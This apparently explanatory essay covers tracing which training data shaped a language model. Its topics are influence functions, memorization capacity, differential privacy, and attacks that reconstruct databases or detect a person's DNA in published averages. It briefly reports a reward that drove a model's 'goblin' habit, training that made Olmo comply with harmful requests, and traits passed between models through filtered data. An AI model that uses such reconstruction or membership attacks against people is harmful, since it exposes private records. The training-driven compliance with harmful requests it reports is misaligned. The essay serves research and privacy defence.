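# Recovering the sources that shaped an AI model, and what aggregation destroys

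## What would it mean to recover the sources that shaped a model?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers called weights, which start at random values and are repeatedly adjusted during training in response to examples of text. Ordinary training leaves no record of which document changed which weight. Recovering the sources means working backwards from the finished model, or from one of its answers, to the material that shaped it. A source is anything whose content could have shaped the model or the answer, such as a document, an author's collected works, a whole data set, or a passage that a user pasted into the prompt. Researchers call one part of this work data attribution, which means scoring training examples for their influence on something the model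 does.

### Training and context

Training works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training code then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes the first and largest stage of training as a search for the weights that minimize the sum of these losses over between 1 and 20 trillion tokens of text.

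The search goes in small steps. For each example the code computes a gradient, the direction and size of the change in the weights that the example calls for. It then averages the gradients over a batch of examples and moves all the weights at once:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$, $B$ for the number of examples in the batch and $\eta$ for a small step size. The minus sign is there because the gradient points in the direction that increases the loss. Systems used in practice refine this rule, but they still average the gradients.

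The Pythia models, a family of small open language models, give a sense of scale. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that each training run took 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens in every batch. The finished weights are therefore the random starting values plus 143,000 updates, each averaged over one batch, drawing on about 146 million sequences in total. Chatbot developers then add more rounds of training, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

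A trained model depends partly on its random starting weights and the order of its training data, not only on what the documents said. Van der Wal and colleagues trained five sizes of Pythia model nine more times each on the same text, with a new random start and a new shuffling each time. Overall accuracy mostly held steady from run to run, but individual answers varied. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between runs settled at around 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These models are tiny by current standards, and bigger ones may agree more, but anyone who compares two models to find the effect of a source still has to account for differences caused by the random start and data order.

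Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and a prompt affects the answer through the context, which includes instructions, pasted documents and earlier conversation. The model computes each new token from its weights and the tokens already in the context, up to roughly 100,000 of them in Krishnamurthy's account. A few worked examples in the context can be enough for a model to pick up a new pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes this as learning but not as training, since no weight changes. The effect of context can still be described mathematically as a change in weights. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that running a transformer block (the repeating unit of these models) with some context gives the same output as running it without that context and with slightly altered weights in one layer. The stored weights do not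 change, however, so an investigator who has only the weights can learn nothing from them about a prompt that came later.

### Membership, content and influence

Someone who asks where a model got something may want to know whether a given item was in the training data (membership), what the item said (content), or how much difference it made (influence).

Take a woman who makes an unusually sweet tomato sauce, and a cookbook that might be behind it. Suppose a library's loan records show that she borrowed the book in 1998, and the library has since pulped its copy. That settles membership, and leaves open both what the book said about sauce and whether she paid any attention. Or suppose she can recite the book's recipe word for word, but a tinned-tomato company printed the same recipe on its labels. Now the investigator has the content and still doesn't know whether she ever opened the book.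 Or suppose she has a twin sister who learned in the same kitchen but missed one summer at their aunt's house, and the sister's sauce isn't sweet. Something that summer made the difference, though nobody can say which of the aunt's cookbooks it was or what was on the page. (Influence does imply that something was there. It doesn't supply the title.)

A language model can also reproduce text that does not appear verbatim in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it reproduced exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, reduced this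 to about 1%. Many of the passages that could still be completed had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data or followed a simple pattern such as counting.

The answer people need tends to depend on their purpose. Those debugging unwanted behaviour want to know what influenced the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors; use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after one release. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Staff then compared outputs from training with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the data sets they audited. A search for websites that often mention goblins would have missed the role of this reward.

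Ai2 (2026), a research institute that publishes its training data, describes a second case. The company Goodfire investigated why one stage of training had made Ai2's Olmo model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to particular examples that marked the compliant answer as the better one, and then tested targeted changes to the data.

An auditor may care more about membership, such as whether private records went in or whether text that a developer promised to remove is out. Authors who want credit or payment could ask for either membership or influence. Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors comes to about $3,100 per title. Paying per title requires a list of titles but no estimate of how each book affected the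 model. Payment in proportion to influence would be far harder to work out. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes collective payment instead, on the grounds that work-by-work licensing can't reach most of the content in training sets.

### Influence is a comparison

The twin sister is the important part of the cookbook story. Influence is a claim about a model that usually doesn't exist, the one that would have come out of training without the source. The reference test is leave-one-out. Train one model on all the data, train another in the same way on all the data except a single source, and compare the two:

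$$\text{influence of } s = B(\text{model from all data}) - B(\text{model from all data except } s)$$

$B$ is the behaviour in question, such as the probability the model gives a certain sentence. Training is partly random, so a careful version averages over several random starts and data orders. Methods that estimate the result without retraining come later.

The same comparison is easy for a source in the context, because it only requires running the same model again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of supplied information, keeps everything else, and samples four new answers to see whether they change. Under this definition, a document that supports an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence, even if the document is accurate and relevant.

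Finding training text that resembles the output is no substitute for the comparison, because similar text may not have caused the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that finds word-for-word matches between an answer and 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about four and a half seconds, but warns users not to read a match as a cause. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about a method that ranks training examples by how similarly the model represents them.

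One reason is redundancy. If a sentence the model produces appears on a thousand web pages, it matches every one of them, but deleting any single page would probably change nothing. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) found that when image generators had a large training set, removing the training image that looked most like a generated one made no visible difference to the output.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compares resemblance with influence in a model with 8 billion weights. Keyword search was much better than a gradient-based method at finding passages that stated a given fact. But when the model was given one extra training step on each retrieved passage, the gradient-based method's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for keyword search.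 Some of the gradient-based method's passages look irrelevant at first. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), its top passage was about a different man, a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The name alone may have been enough to support the guess. The extra training step isn't a leave-one-out test, which Chang and colleagues considered infeasible at this scale, and it probably favors the gradient-based method because it is itself a gradient step. The gap is still evidence against assuming that a passage stating a fact is the one the model learned it from.

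A source can also influence a model without resembling its output. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to favour owls, had it produce lists of numbers, and filtered out everything except the numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Copies trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no such shift, and this comparison is evidence that the lists influenced the model. The same lists had no effect when they were placed in the context instead of used for training. The effect requires teacher and student to start from the same or a closely matched model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties it to LoRA, a form of training that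 adjusts a small set of added weights, so how widely it occurs is disputed. Where it does occur, a search of the training data for owls would find nothing. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where data and models come from, as well as how models behave.

### How recovery can fail

The question of which sources shaped a model sometimes has no single answer. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed influence exactly for a simple classifier of clothing images, so the differences they found between rankings were not due to error. The ranking of the most influential examples changed when they measured the model's raw score for a class instead of its loss, and again when they gave an example extra weight instead of removing it. Rankings based on one further training step were almost unrelated to rankings based on letting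 the model settle fully after a slight reweighting.

*Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that leave-one-out removes only the information unique to an example. Two copies of an article could therefore each score close to zero even if the pair matters a lot. Membership has a similar problem, since Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found no single length of overlap that works as the test for "the same text". More computing power doesn't solve these problems, because the investigator still has to specify which question is meant.

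In other cases the answer exists, but nobody can afford to compute it. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note that complete leave-one-out testing requires retraining the model once for every training example. The largest model that OLMoTrace covers has 3.2 billion training documents, so the full test would take 3.2 billion further training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developing a single leading system already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing groups of documents would take even more runs, since 3.2 billion documents form about five billion billion pairs. Many practical methods score each example separately and add up the scores, but *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this over-counts near-duplicates.

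Sometimes the information needed to recover a source is gone. If two different histories would have left exactly the same evidence, no calculation on that evidence can distinguish them. For example, if a deleted prompt drew the one-word answer "Yes", countless prompts could have produced it. A source is identifiable when the evidence fits it and no alternative fits equally well. Otherwise, recovering it requires outside information, such as a surviving log or a list of candidate documents. In practice, though, it is hard to tell whether information is missing or just hard to extract. If someone tries to rebuild a document from a model's weights and fails, the document may still have left a trace that the method was too weak to find.

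## What does adding up many contributions destroy, and what does it leave?

Fitting a straight line through the origin is about the smallest training run there is. The model is $y = wx$, with a single weight $w$, and the usual rule picks the slope that minimizes the sum of squared errors:

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

For the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), the products xy sum to 2 + 6 = 8 and the squares x² sum to 1 + 4 = 5, so the slope is 8/5, or 1.6. The single point (√5, 8/√5), roughly (2.24, 3.58), gives the same slope because its product is also 8 and its square is also 5. The fit depends on the data only through these two sums, so someone who has both sums can't tell whether there were two points or one, or where they were. Someone who has only the slope knows even less, because (1, 1.6) would also produce it. Later data won't reveal the difference either, because adding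 the same new point to both datasets keeps their sums equal.

Outside knowledge can recover some of the lost information. Suppose the investigator has the two sums and also knows that there were exactly two points, with positive whole-number coordinates. The only squares that add up to 5 are 1 and 4, so the $x$ values were 1 and 2. The $y$ values must satisfy $y_1 + 2y_2 = 8$, so $(y_1, y_2)$ is (2, 3), (4, 2) or (6, 1). If someone also recorded that the $y$ values added up to 5, only the original pair, (2, 3), fits.

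### When a total can be undone

A training step adds up gradients in much the same way. Suppose a toy model has three weights, and the investigator knows that the batch came from a list of three candidate examples, each used at most once, with gradients A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). If the total is (1, 1, 0), the batch was A and B, so the investigator can recover it even though the code stored only the sum. Now add a fourth candidate, D = (1, 1, 0). The batch could have been A and B or D alone, and the investigator can't tell which from the total, however much computation they do.

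In general the investigator has to solve

$$c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2 + \dots + c_N g_N = \text{total}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of candidate $i$ and $c_i$ is 1 if that candidate was in the batch and 0 if it wasn't. With $d$ weights this is $d$ equations in $N$ unknowns. The solution is unique whenever the candidates are linearly independent, meaning that no candidate's gradient is a weighted sum of the others, and that can only happen when $N$ is no larger than $d$.

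A total can sometimes identify its batch even when there are more candidates than weights, because each candidate is either left out (0) or included once (1). In a model with one weight and candidate gradients 1, 2, 4 and 8, a total of 11 can only be 1 + 2 + 8. But $N$ candidates form $2^N$ possible batches, while a total stored as $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{bd}$ values, so once $N$ exceeds $bd$, at least two different batches must share a total.

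A language model's gradient has millions or billions of entries, while a batch in the Pythia runs had 1,024 sequences. An investigator with one recorded update, the weights at that moment and a list of candidate sequences therefore has plenty of equations to work out which ones were in the batch. The finished weights are harder to work from because they merge 143,000 updates into one total, and each gradient depended on weights that training has since overwritten. Two copies of an article also have identical gradients at any given moment, so the total can't show which copy the batch contained. Close paraphrases have nearly identical gradients, and rounding can erase the difference. Without a candidate list, an investigator can split a total such as (1, 1, 0) in infinitely many ways, including two contributions of (0.5, 0.5, 0).

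### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a general result about chains of this kind. It measures uncertainty about a quantity $X$ by its entropy $H(X)$, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which seeing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Let $X$ be the training data, $Y$ the weights, and $Z$ anything computed from the weights, such as an answer or an attempted reconstruction. If $Z$ depends on the data only through the weights, then

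$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

No later analysis of a model's weights can restore information that training has removed from them. This follows from the data processing inequality, which Tulsiani (2025) proves in a few lines in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory*.

The inequality has a companion that turns missing information into a rate of wrong guesses. Fano's inequality, also in Tulsiani's notes, bounds the chance of error $p$ when the truth is one of $K$ possibilities:

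$$H_2(p) + p \log_2(K-1) \ge H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$, which is at most one bit. Suppose the source is one of 1,024 equally likely documents, which is ten bits of uncertainty, and the weights carry five of those bits. Then any method of guessing the source from the weights is wrong more than 40% of the time.

The data processing inequality allows the two amounts of information it compares to be equal, so it doesn't imply that aggregation loses anything. The total of 11 above kept everything about which candidates were present. What an aggregate loses also depends on the question. Tulsiani gives the example of a coin that has one of two known biases. If ten tosses give six heads, that count is compatible with 210 different orders, so the order is lost. But the count is as good as the full sequence for deciding which bias the coin has, which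 makes it a sufficient statistic. The inequality also stops applying once the investigator uses a surviving log or a list of candidates, because the result then no longer depends on the data through the weights alone.

The inequality also ignores how much computation it takes to recover the inputs. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so in information-theoretic terms only their order is lost, but factoring the product may be infeasible. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical measures mislead here because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a small secret seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited computing power could search for the seed, but the string looks like pure noise to any observer with a realistic amount of computing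 time. On their account, computation can create information for a limited observer even though it can't in the classical sense.

### Rebuilding a database from its totals

Statisticians faced these questions long before language models, because statistical agencies publish totals about people whose records they want to keep confidential. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) modelled a database as a string of $n$ secret bits, one per person. A query asks for the sum of the bits over some subset of people, and the answer has noise added. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) presents a version in which the attacker already knows enough about each person to tell them apart but lacks one yes-or-no fact about each.

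If the attacker can ask about every possible subset, and every answer is off by at most 5% of $n$, the number of people, the attacker can recover at least 80% of the secret bits. Any assignment of bits that comes within that margin of every answer will do. For example, suppose there are 100 people, so each answer is off by at most 5, and a guess gets 21 people's bits wrong. At least 11 of the errors must go the same way, say people whose true bit is 1 and whose guessed bit is 0. One query asked about exactly 11 of these people. The true count is 11, so the published answer was at least 6, but the guess implies a count of 0. That is off by more than 5, which rules out the guess. The attacker doesn't need to know which query rules out a guess, because the attacker asked all of them.

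Asking about every subset is impractical, since 100 people have more than $10^{30}$ subsets. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only a number of random queries proportional to $n$, and it finds the solution with linear programming, a standard and fast optimization method. But it requires much more accurate answers, with errors well below $\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 people, that means errors well under 100, or 1% of the database.

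As in the gradient example, each published total supplies one equation. The attack depends on prior knowledge, because the attacker can write these equations only if they know who belongs to each subset. Even when an attacker can't rebuild the database, the data may not be private. Cohen and colleagues describe an agency that deletes a random half of its records and answers queries from the rest. Its answers may reveal everything about the records it kept, even though nobody can use them to recover the deleted ones.

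The US Census Bureau tested its own tables this way in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2025). *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) looks at the harder problem of rebuilding household tables, which have more columns to fill and about as many statistics to fill them from. For any block, many different sets of households would produce the same published figures. But some individual records appear in every set, so an attacker can be certain of them but not of the rest of the block. Similarly, in the gradient example with candidates A, B, C and D, we can rule out C but can't tell whether A was in the batch.

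### Finding one person in a mixture

Reconstruction is a lot to ask. An attacker who already has a suspect may only want to know whether that person's data went into the total. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this can work when the person's share is tiny. Their method uses SNPs, places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each one a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant, which makes that person's own frequency 0, 0.5 or 1. For marker $j$, the test compares the person's frequency $Y_j$ with the frequency in the mixture, $M_j$, and in a reference population, $P_j$:

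$$D_j = |Y_j - P_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

A positive value means the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. Suppose the variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the population, and a person with two copies supplies 1% of the DNA in a mixture that is otherwise typical. That person shifts the mixture from 0.5 to 0.505, and $D_j$ is 0.005. A single marker is useless, since chance differences between groups of people are much larger than that. The test therefore averages over all $m$ markers and divides by the expected scatter of the average:

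$$T = \frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{SD}(D)/\sqrt{m}}$$

The person's contributions all shift the result in the same direction, while chance differences tend to cancel, so the evidence grows with the square root of the number of markers. In simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 markers were enough to detect people who supplied between 10% and 0.1% of the DNA. Homer and colleagues then tested mixtures of real DNA. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor, including those whose share was well under 1%, with no false positives. In these mixtures, 50,000 markers separated people as well as about 500,000 did.

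The test needs the suspect's genotype and a reference population with similar ancestry. It can't produce the genome of an unknown contributor. In mixtures of only two people, close relatives of a contributor also tested positive, though they had supplied no DNA. The same problem arises for a document when the training data contains a near-duplicate of it. Even so, the result surprised geneticists, who had been publishing average frequencies partly to mask individuals. Major funders responded by restricting access to those averages.

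Homer's team assumed accurate averages. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, asked whether distortion would be enough to stop the attack, and found a simple test that survives a good deal of it. Code each of $d$ attributes as +1 or −1. Let $y$ be the target's attributes, $z$ those of one random person from the same population, and $q$ the published averages. The test declares the target a member of the data set if

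$$\sum_j y_j q_j - \sum_j z_j q_j > \sqrt{8d \ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of wrongly naming an outsider. If the target is an outsider, the two sums differ only by chance, and the difference is typically on the order of $\sqrt{d}$. If the target is a member and the averages are exact, each average contains $1/n$ of the target's own value, and these small agreements add up to something like $d/n$. That overtakes $\sqrt{d}$ once $d$ is larger than about $n^2$, so doubling the size of the group quadruples the number of attributes the attacker needs.

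Dwork and colleagues proved that roughly $n^2 \log(1/\delta)$ attributes are still enough when every average is off by some fixed amount. The test's chance of naming an outsider as a member stays below $\delta$ however inaccurate the averages are. For members, the guarantee is only that the test will catch at least one of them with probability $1-\delta$. This guarantee also requires attributes that vary independently and population frequencies that the publisher couldn't have guessed without looking at the data.

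The attack can need far fewer published attributes when the averages are more accurate and the attacker knows more about the population. If the averages are accurate to within $\alpha$ and the attacker has on the order of $\log(n)/\alpha^2$ reference people instead of one, about $\alpha^2 n^2$ attributes are enough (up to logarithmic factors), and the attack identifies about $1/\alpha^2$ members. Earlier work in genetics had already shown that a number of attributes proportional to $n$ is enough when the averages are exact and the reference group is about as large as the data set. Membership tests on language models likewise start from a candidate document and some idea of how the model would treat comparable text that was not in its training data.

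### Limiting recovery on purpose

A publisher who wants to stop such tests has to add noise, and Dwork and colleagues found that defeating theirs takes nearly as much noise as achieving a far stronger guarantee called differential privacy. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outcomes $E$,

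$$P[M(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(S') \in E] + \delta$$

In the regression, two histories led to exactly the same sums. Differential privacy deliberately creates a similar ambiguity. For any two data sets that differ in one record, it makes any result about as likely under one as under the other. This guarantee holds even against someone who knows every other record.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google applied this to a language model with a billion weights. At each step, the training code shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, so that no sequence can move the weights by more than a known amount, and then adds random noise to the batch. Batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, which lets the shared signal stand out above the noise while each single contribution stays hidden in it. The training guaranteed $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each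 sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, someone who starts with even odds that a particular sequence was in the data can end up at most about 88% sure, leaving aside the negligible $\delta$. The guarantee also limits influence, because across random runs of training, removing one sequence can't change the probability of any behaviour by more than a factor of about 7.4, plus $\delta$.

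Google then gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of roughly a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It found no exact or approximate reproduction, whereas every ordinary Gemma model it compared showed some. But this protection came with a large drop in performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. VaultGemma scored 11.2, while a conventionally trained Gemma model of about the same size scored 39.8. The gap was much smaller on SIQA, which tests everyday social reasoning, at 46.2 against 49.3. This pattern would make sense if models learn rare facts from only a few sequences, whose influence the noise is meant to hide, though the two scores alone don't establish it.

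The guarantee covers individual sequences, not whole documents or facts. Google's sampling could put the same document into the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Under the standard rule for groups, $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of copies, so it reaches 14 for seven copies of one sequence. The factor $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million, so the guarantee places almost no limit on their combined influence.

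### How much the weights can hold

Ordinary training adds no such noise, but the weights still have a finite size. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that size models can use to store data in *How much do language models memorize?*. They defined memorization through compression, which follows directly from the loss. If a model gives the next token a probability of one half, that token can be encoded in one bit. Without the model, a token chosen at random from 2,048 options would take 11 bits, so the model has supplied ten bits about it.

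Random data is useful for measuring how much a model stores because it contains no patterns. A model that predicts "4" after "2 + 2 =" may have learned arithmetic without ever seeing that line, but it can predict a random string only if it has stored it. Morris and colleagues trained small models on increasingly large collections of random strings, each 64 tokens long and containing 704 bits. The number of bits stored rose with the size of the collection until it reached a limit. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Across model sizes, it was about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the additional bits held no data.

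The number of bits stored per weight isn't a universal constant. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues trained models on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and counted a success only when the model got every fact right. Their larger data sets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight for LoRA, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 in another set-up. Some of the spread probably comes from training time. Basareh and colleagues point to earlier work in which models stored one bit per weight after seeing each fact 100 times and two bits after 1,000 times. These are all amounts that some training run achieved, so the true capacity could be higher, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the file, which limits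 a 16-bit weight to 16 bits.

The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 is a convenient comparison because Ai2 publishes its training data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the first stage of training used 5.9 trillion tokens. The table shows the number of these tokens per bit the weights could store.

| Basis for the estimate | Bits per weight | Capacity of 7 billion weights | Training tokens per bit |
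|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 0.7 GB | about 1,100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.8 GB | about 400 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.2 GB | about 235 |
| Every bit of a 16-bit weight | 16 | 14 GB | about 53 |

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the same text at 23.7 terabytes, about 7,500 times the 3.2 gigabytes in the third row. That ratio overstates how much information the text holds, because it allows four bytes per token and text compresses well. Morris and colleagues equate 15 trillion tokens with about 7 terabytes, or a little under four bits per token, and at that rate the Olmo text is still nearly 900 times too big. The 3.2-gigabyte estimate extrapolates from models of at most 20 million weights to one several hundred times larger, but no plausible error in it closes the gap. Even the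 hard limit in the last row leaves only one bit for every 53 tokens, so most of the exact wording must be gone.

We can't infer from an average like this how much of a particular document the model has stored. At just under four bits per token, 3.2 gigabytes could store close to seven billion tokens word for word, or roughly 50,000 novels, if the weights held nothing else. The capacity limit therefore doesn't rule out that the weights contain a given book in full, though whether anyone could extract it is a separate problem.

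The weights do have to hold other things, and Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text suggest how the space is divided. As the amount of deduplicated text grew, models first stored details of individual passages. Once the text exceeded the models' capacity, patterns shared by many passages began to replace those details. With enough text, the models completed training passages at nearly the same rate as passages they had never seen.

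## How is influence calculated when the training data are known?

The line from the last section is quick to refit without one of its points. Removing (1, 2) lowers the slope from 1.60 to 1.50, and removing (2, 3) raises it to 2.00. Nobody can retrain a language model without each of its documents in turn, so researchers estimate the effect instead. The standard estimate, the influence function, comes from 1970s statistics. It calculates the effect of giving one example very slightly less weight in training, then scales that effect up to full removal.

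### From one example to a change in behaviour

The derivation needs the Hessian, which describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights. The gradient gives the slope of the loss along each weight, and the Hessian describes how fast those slopes change as the weights move. For a model with one weight, the Hessian is a single number, which is large if the loss forms a narrow valley and small if the valley is wide. It becomes a $d$ by $d$ table when there are $d$ weights, because moving any weight can change the slope along any other.

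Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss of example $i$ and $L(\theta)$ for the sum of all the losses. Suppose training has reached the lowest point of $L$, where the gradients of all the examples cancel. Now multiply the loss of example $i$ by $1-\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon = 0$ is the original training and $\varepsilon = 1$ is removal. The lowest point shifts to some new position $\theta(\varepsilon)$, where the gradients must cancel again:

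$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon \, \nabla \ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the speed at which the lowest point starts to move. With $H$ for the Hessian of $L$ and $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$ at the trained weights, the result is

$$H\,\theta'(0) - g_i = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta'(0) = H^{-1} g_i$$

The influence function assumes that this speed stays the same all the way to $\varepsilon = 1$, which makes $H^{-1}g_i$ the estimated shift in the weights. To turn it into a change in some behaviour $B$, multiply by the query gradient $q$, the rate at which $B$ changes as each weight moves:

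$$B(\text{without } i) - B(\text{with } i) \approx q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

(Influence as defined earlier is the full model minus the reduced one, so it has the opposite sign.)

For the line, take half the squared error as the loss, which doesn't change the best slope and saves a factor of two. The gradient of a point is then $x(wx - y)$, and the Hessian is the sum of the squared $x$ values, 1 + 4 = 5. At the fitted slope of 1.6, the point (1, 2) has gradient 1 × (1.6 − 2) = −0.4 and the point (2, 3) has gradient 2 × (3.2 − 3) = 0.4. They cancel, as they should. Dividing each by 5 gives shifts of −0.08 and 0.08:

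| Point removed | Estimated slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| (2, 3) | 1.68 | 2.00 |

If the behaviour of interest is the line's prediction at $x = 3$, the query gradient is 3. Removing (2, 3) should then raise the prediction by 3 × 0.08 = 0.24, from 4.80 to 5.04, but it actually raises it to 6.00.

### Leverage and Newton steps

The estimate for (2, 3) is only a fifth of the true change. Both points pull on the slope equally hard, but (2, 3) supplies four of the five units of curvature. Removing it cuts the curvature from 5 to 1, but the formula still divides by 5. The exact slope is $w(\varepsilon) = (8 - 6\varepsilon)/(5 - 4\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the point's weight removed. Halfway to removal, the exact slope is 1.67 and the straight-line estimate is 1.64, so most of the error comes in the second half.

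Statisticians call a point's share of the curvature its leverage, $h$, which is 0.2 for (1, 2) and 0.8 for (2, 3). Dividing each estimated shift by $1 - h$ gives −0.08/0.8 = −0.10 and 0.08/0.2 = 0.40. The corrected slopes are therefore 1.50 and 2.00, both exact.

The corrected estimate is a Newton step, which moves from the old optimum to where the minimum would be if the loss on the remaining data were a parabola. With squared error the loss is a parabola, so one step is exact, as Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. For other losses the step is an approximation, though usually a better one than the plain influence function. They analysed logistic regression, a simple classifier, on random data with far more examples than weights. When the number of weights $d$ is much larger than the number of removed examples $k$,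 the Newton step's error is smaller than the influence function's by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d/k}$. For 400 weights and four removed examples, it is about ten times smaller.

Newton steps are rare in large models because each set of removed examples needs its own inverse Hessian, whereas influence functions use the same one for every set. The influence estimate for a group is also the sum of its members' scores. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) keep this additivity by taking a separate Newton step for each example and adding the results. For logistic regression, this again means dividing by $1 - h$. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from classifiers of images, emails and sounds, then refitted them. Plain influence functions typically underestimated the change, while the rescaled version came close to it. The two methods agree when examples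 far outnumber weights, because no single example then contributes much of the curvature.

### The linear datamodelling score

A line with two points can be checked by hand, but for a neural network the check is a retraining experiment, and the usual summary of it is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Researchers draw $M$ random sets of examples, $S_1$ to $S_M$, and retrain the model without each set in turn. For a given query, such as a test sentence, they record the true change in loss, $\Delta(S_j)$. They also predict it as $\hat\Delta(S_j)$, by adding up the estimated effects of removing each example in the set. Then

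$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big([\hat\Delta(S_1), \dots, \hat\Delta(S_M)],\ [\Delta(S_1), \dots, \Delta(S_M)]\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. It is 1 if the predictions put the sets in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. The final score is an average over many queries. It takes a lot of computing: Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for a single experiment.

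The LDS depends only on order, so a high score doesn't mean that the predicted sizes are right. The two estimates for the line, −0.08 and 0.08, are in the same order as the true changes, −0.10 and 0.40, so they would score a perfect 1.

Researchers also run the test in two different ways. Wang and colleagues train on random halves of the data and average the results over several random starts, which tests predictions about the training procedure in general. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) keeps the random start and data order fixed and removes as little as 1% of the data, which tests predictions about how one specific model would have differed. The same score therefore means different things on the two tests.

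### Approximating the curvature

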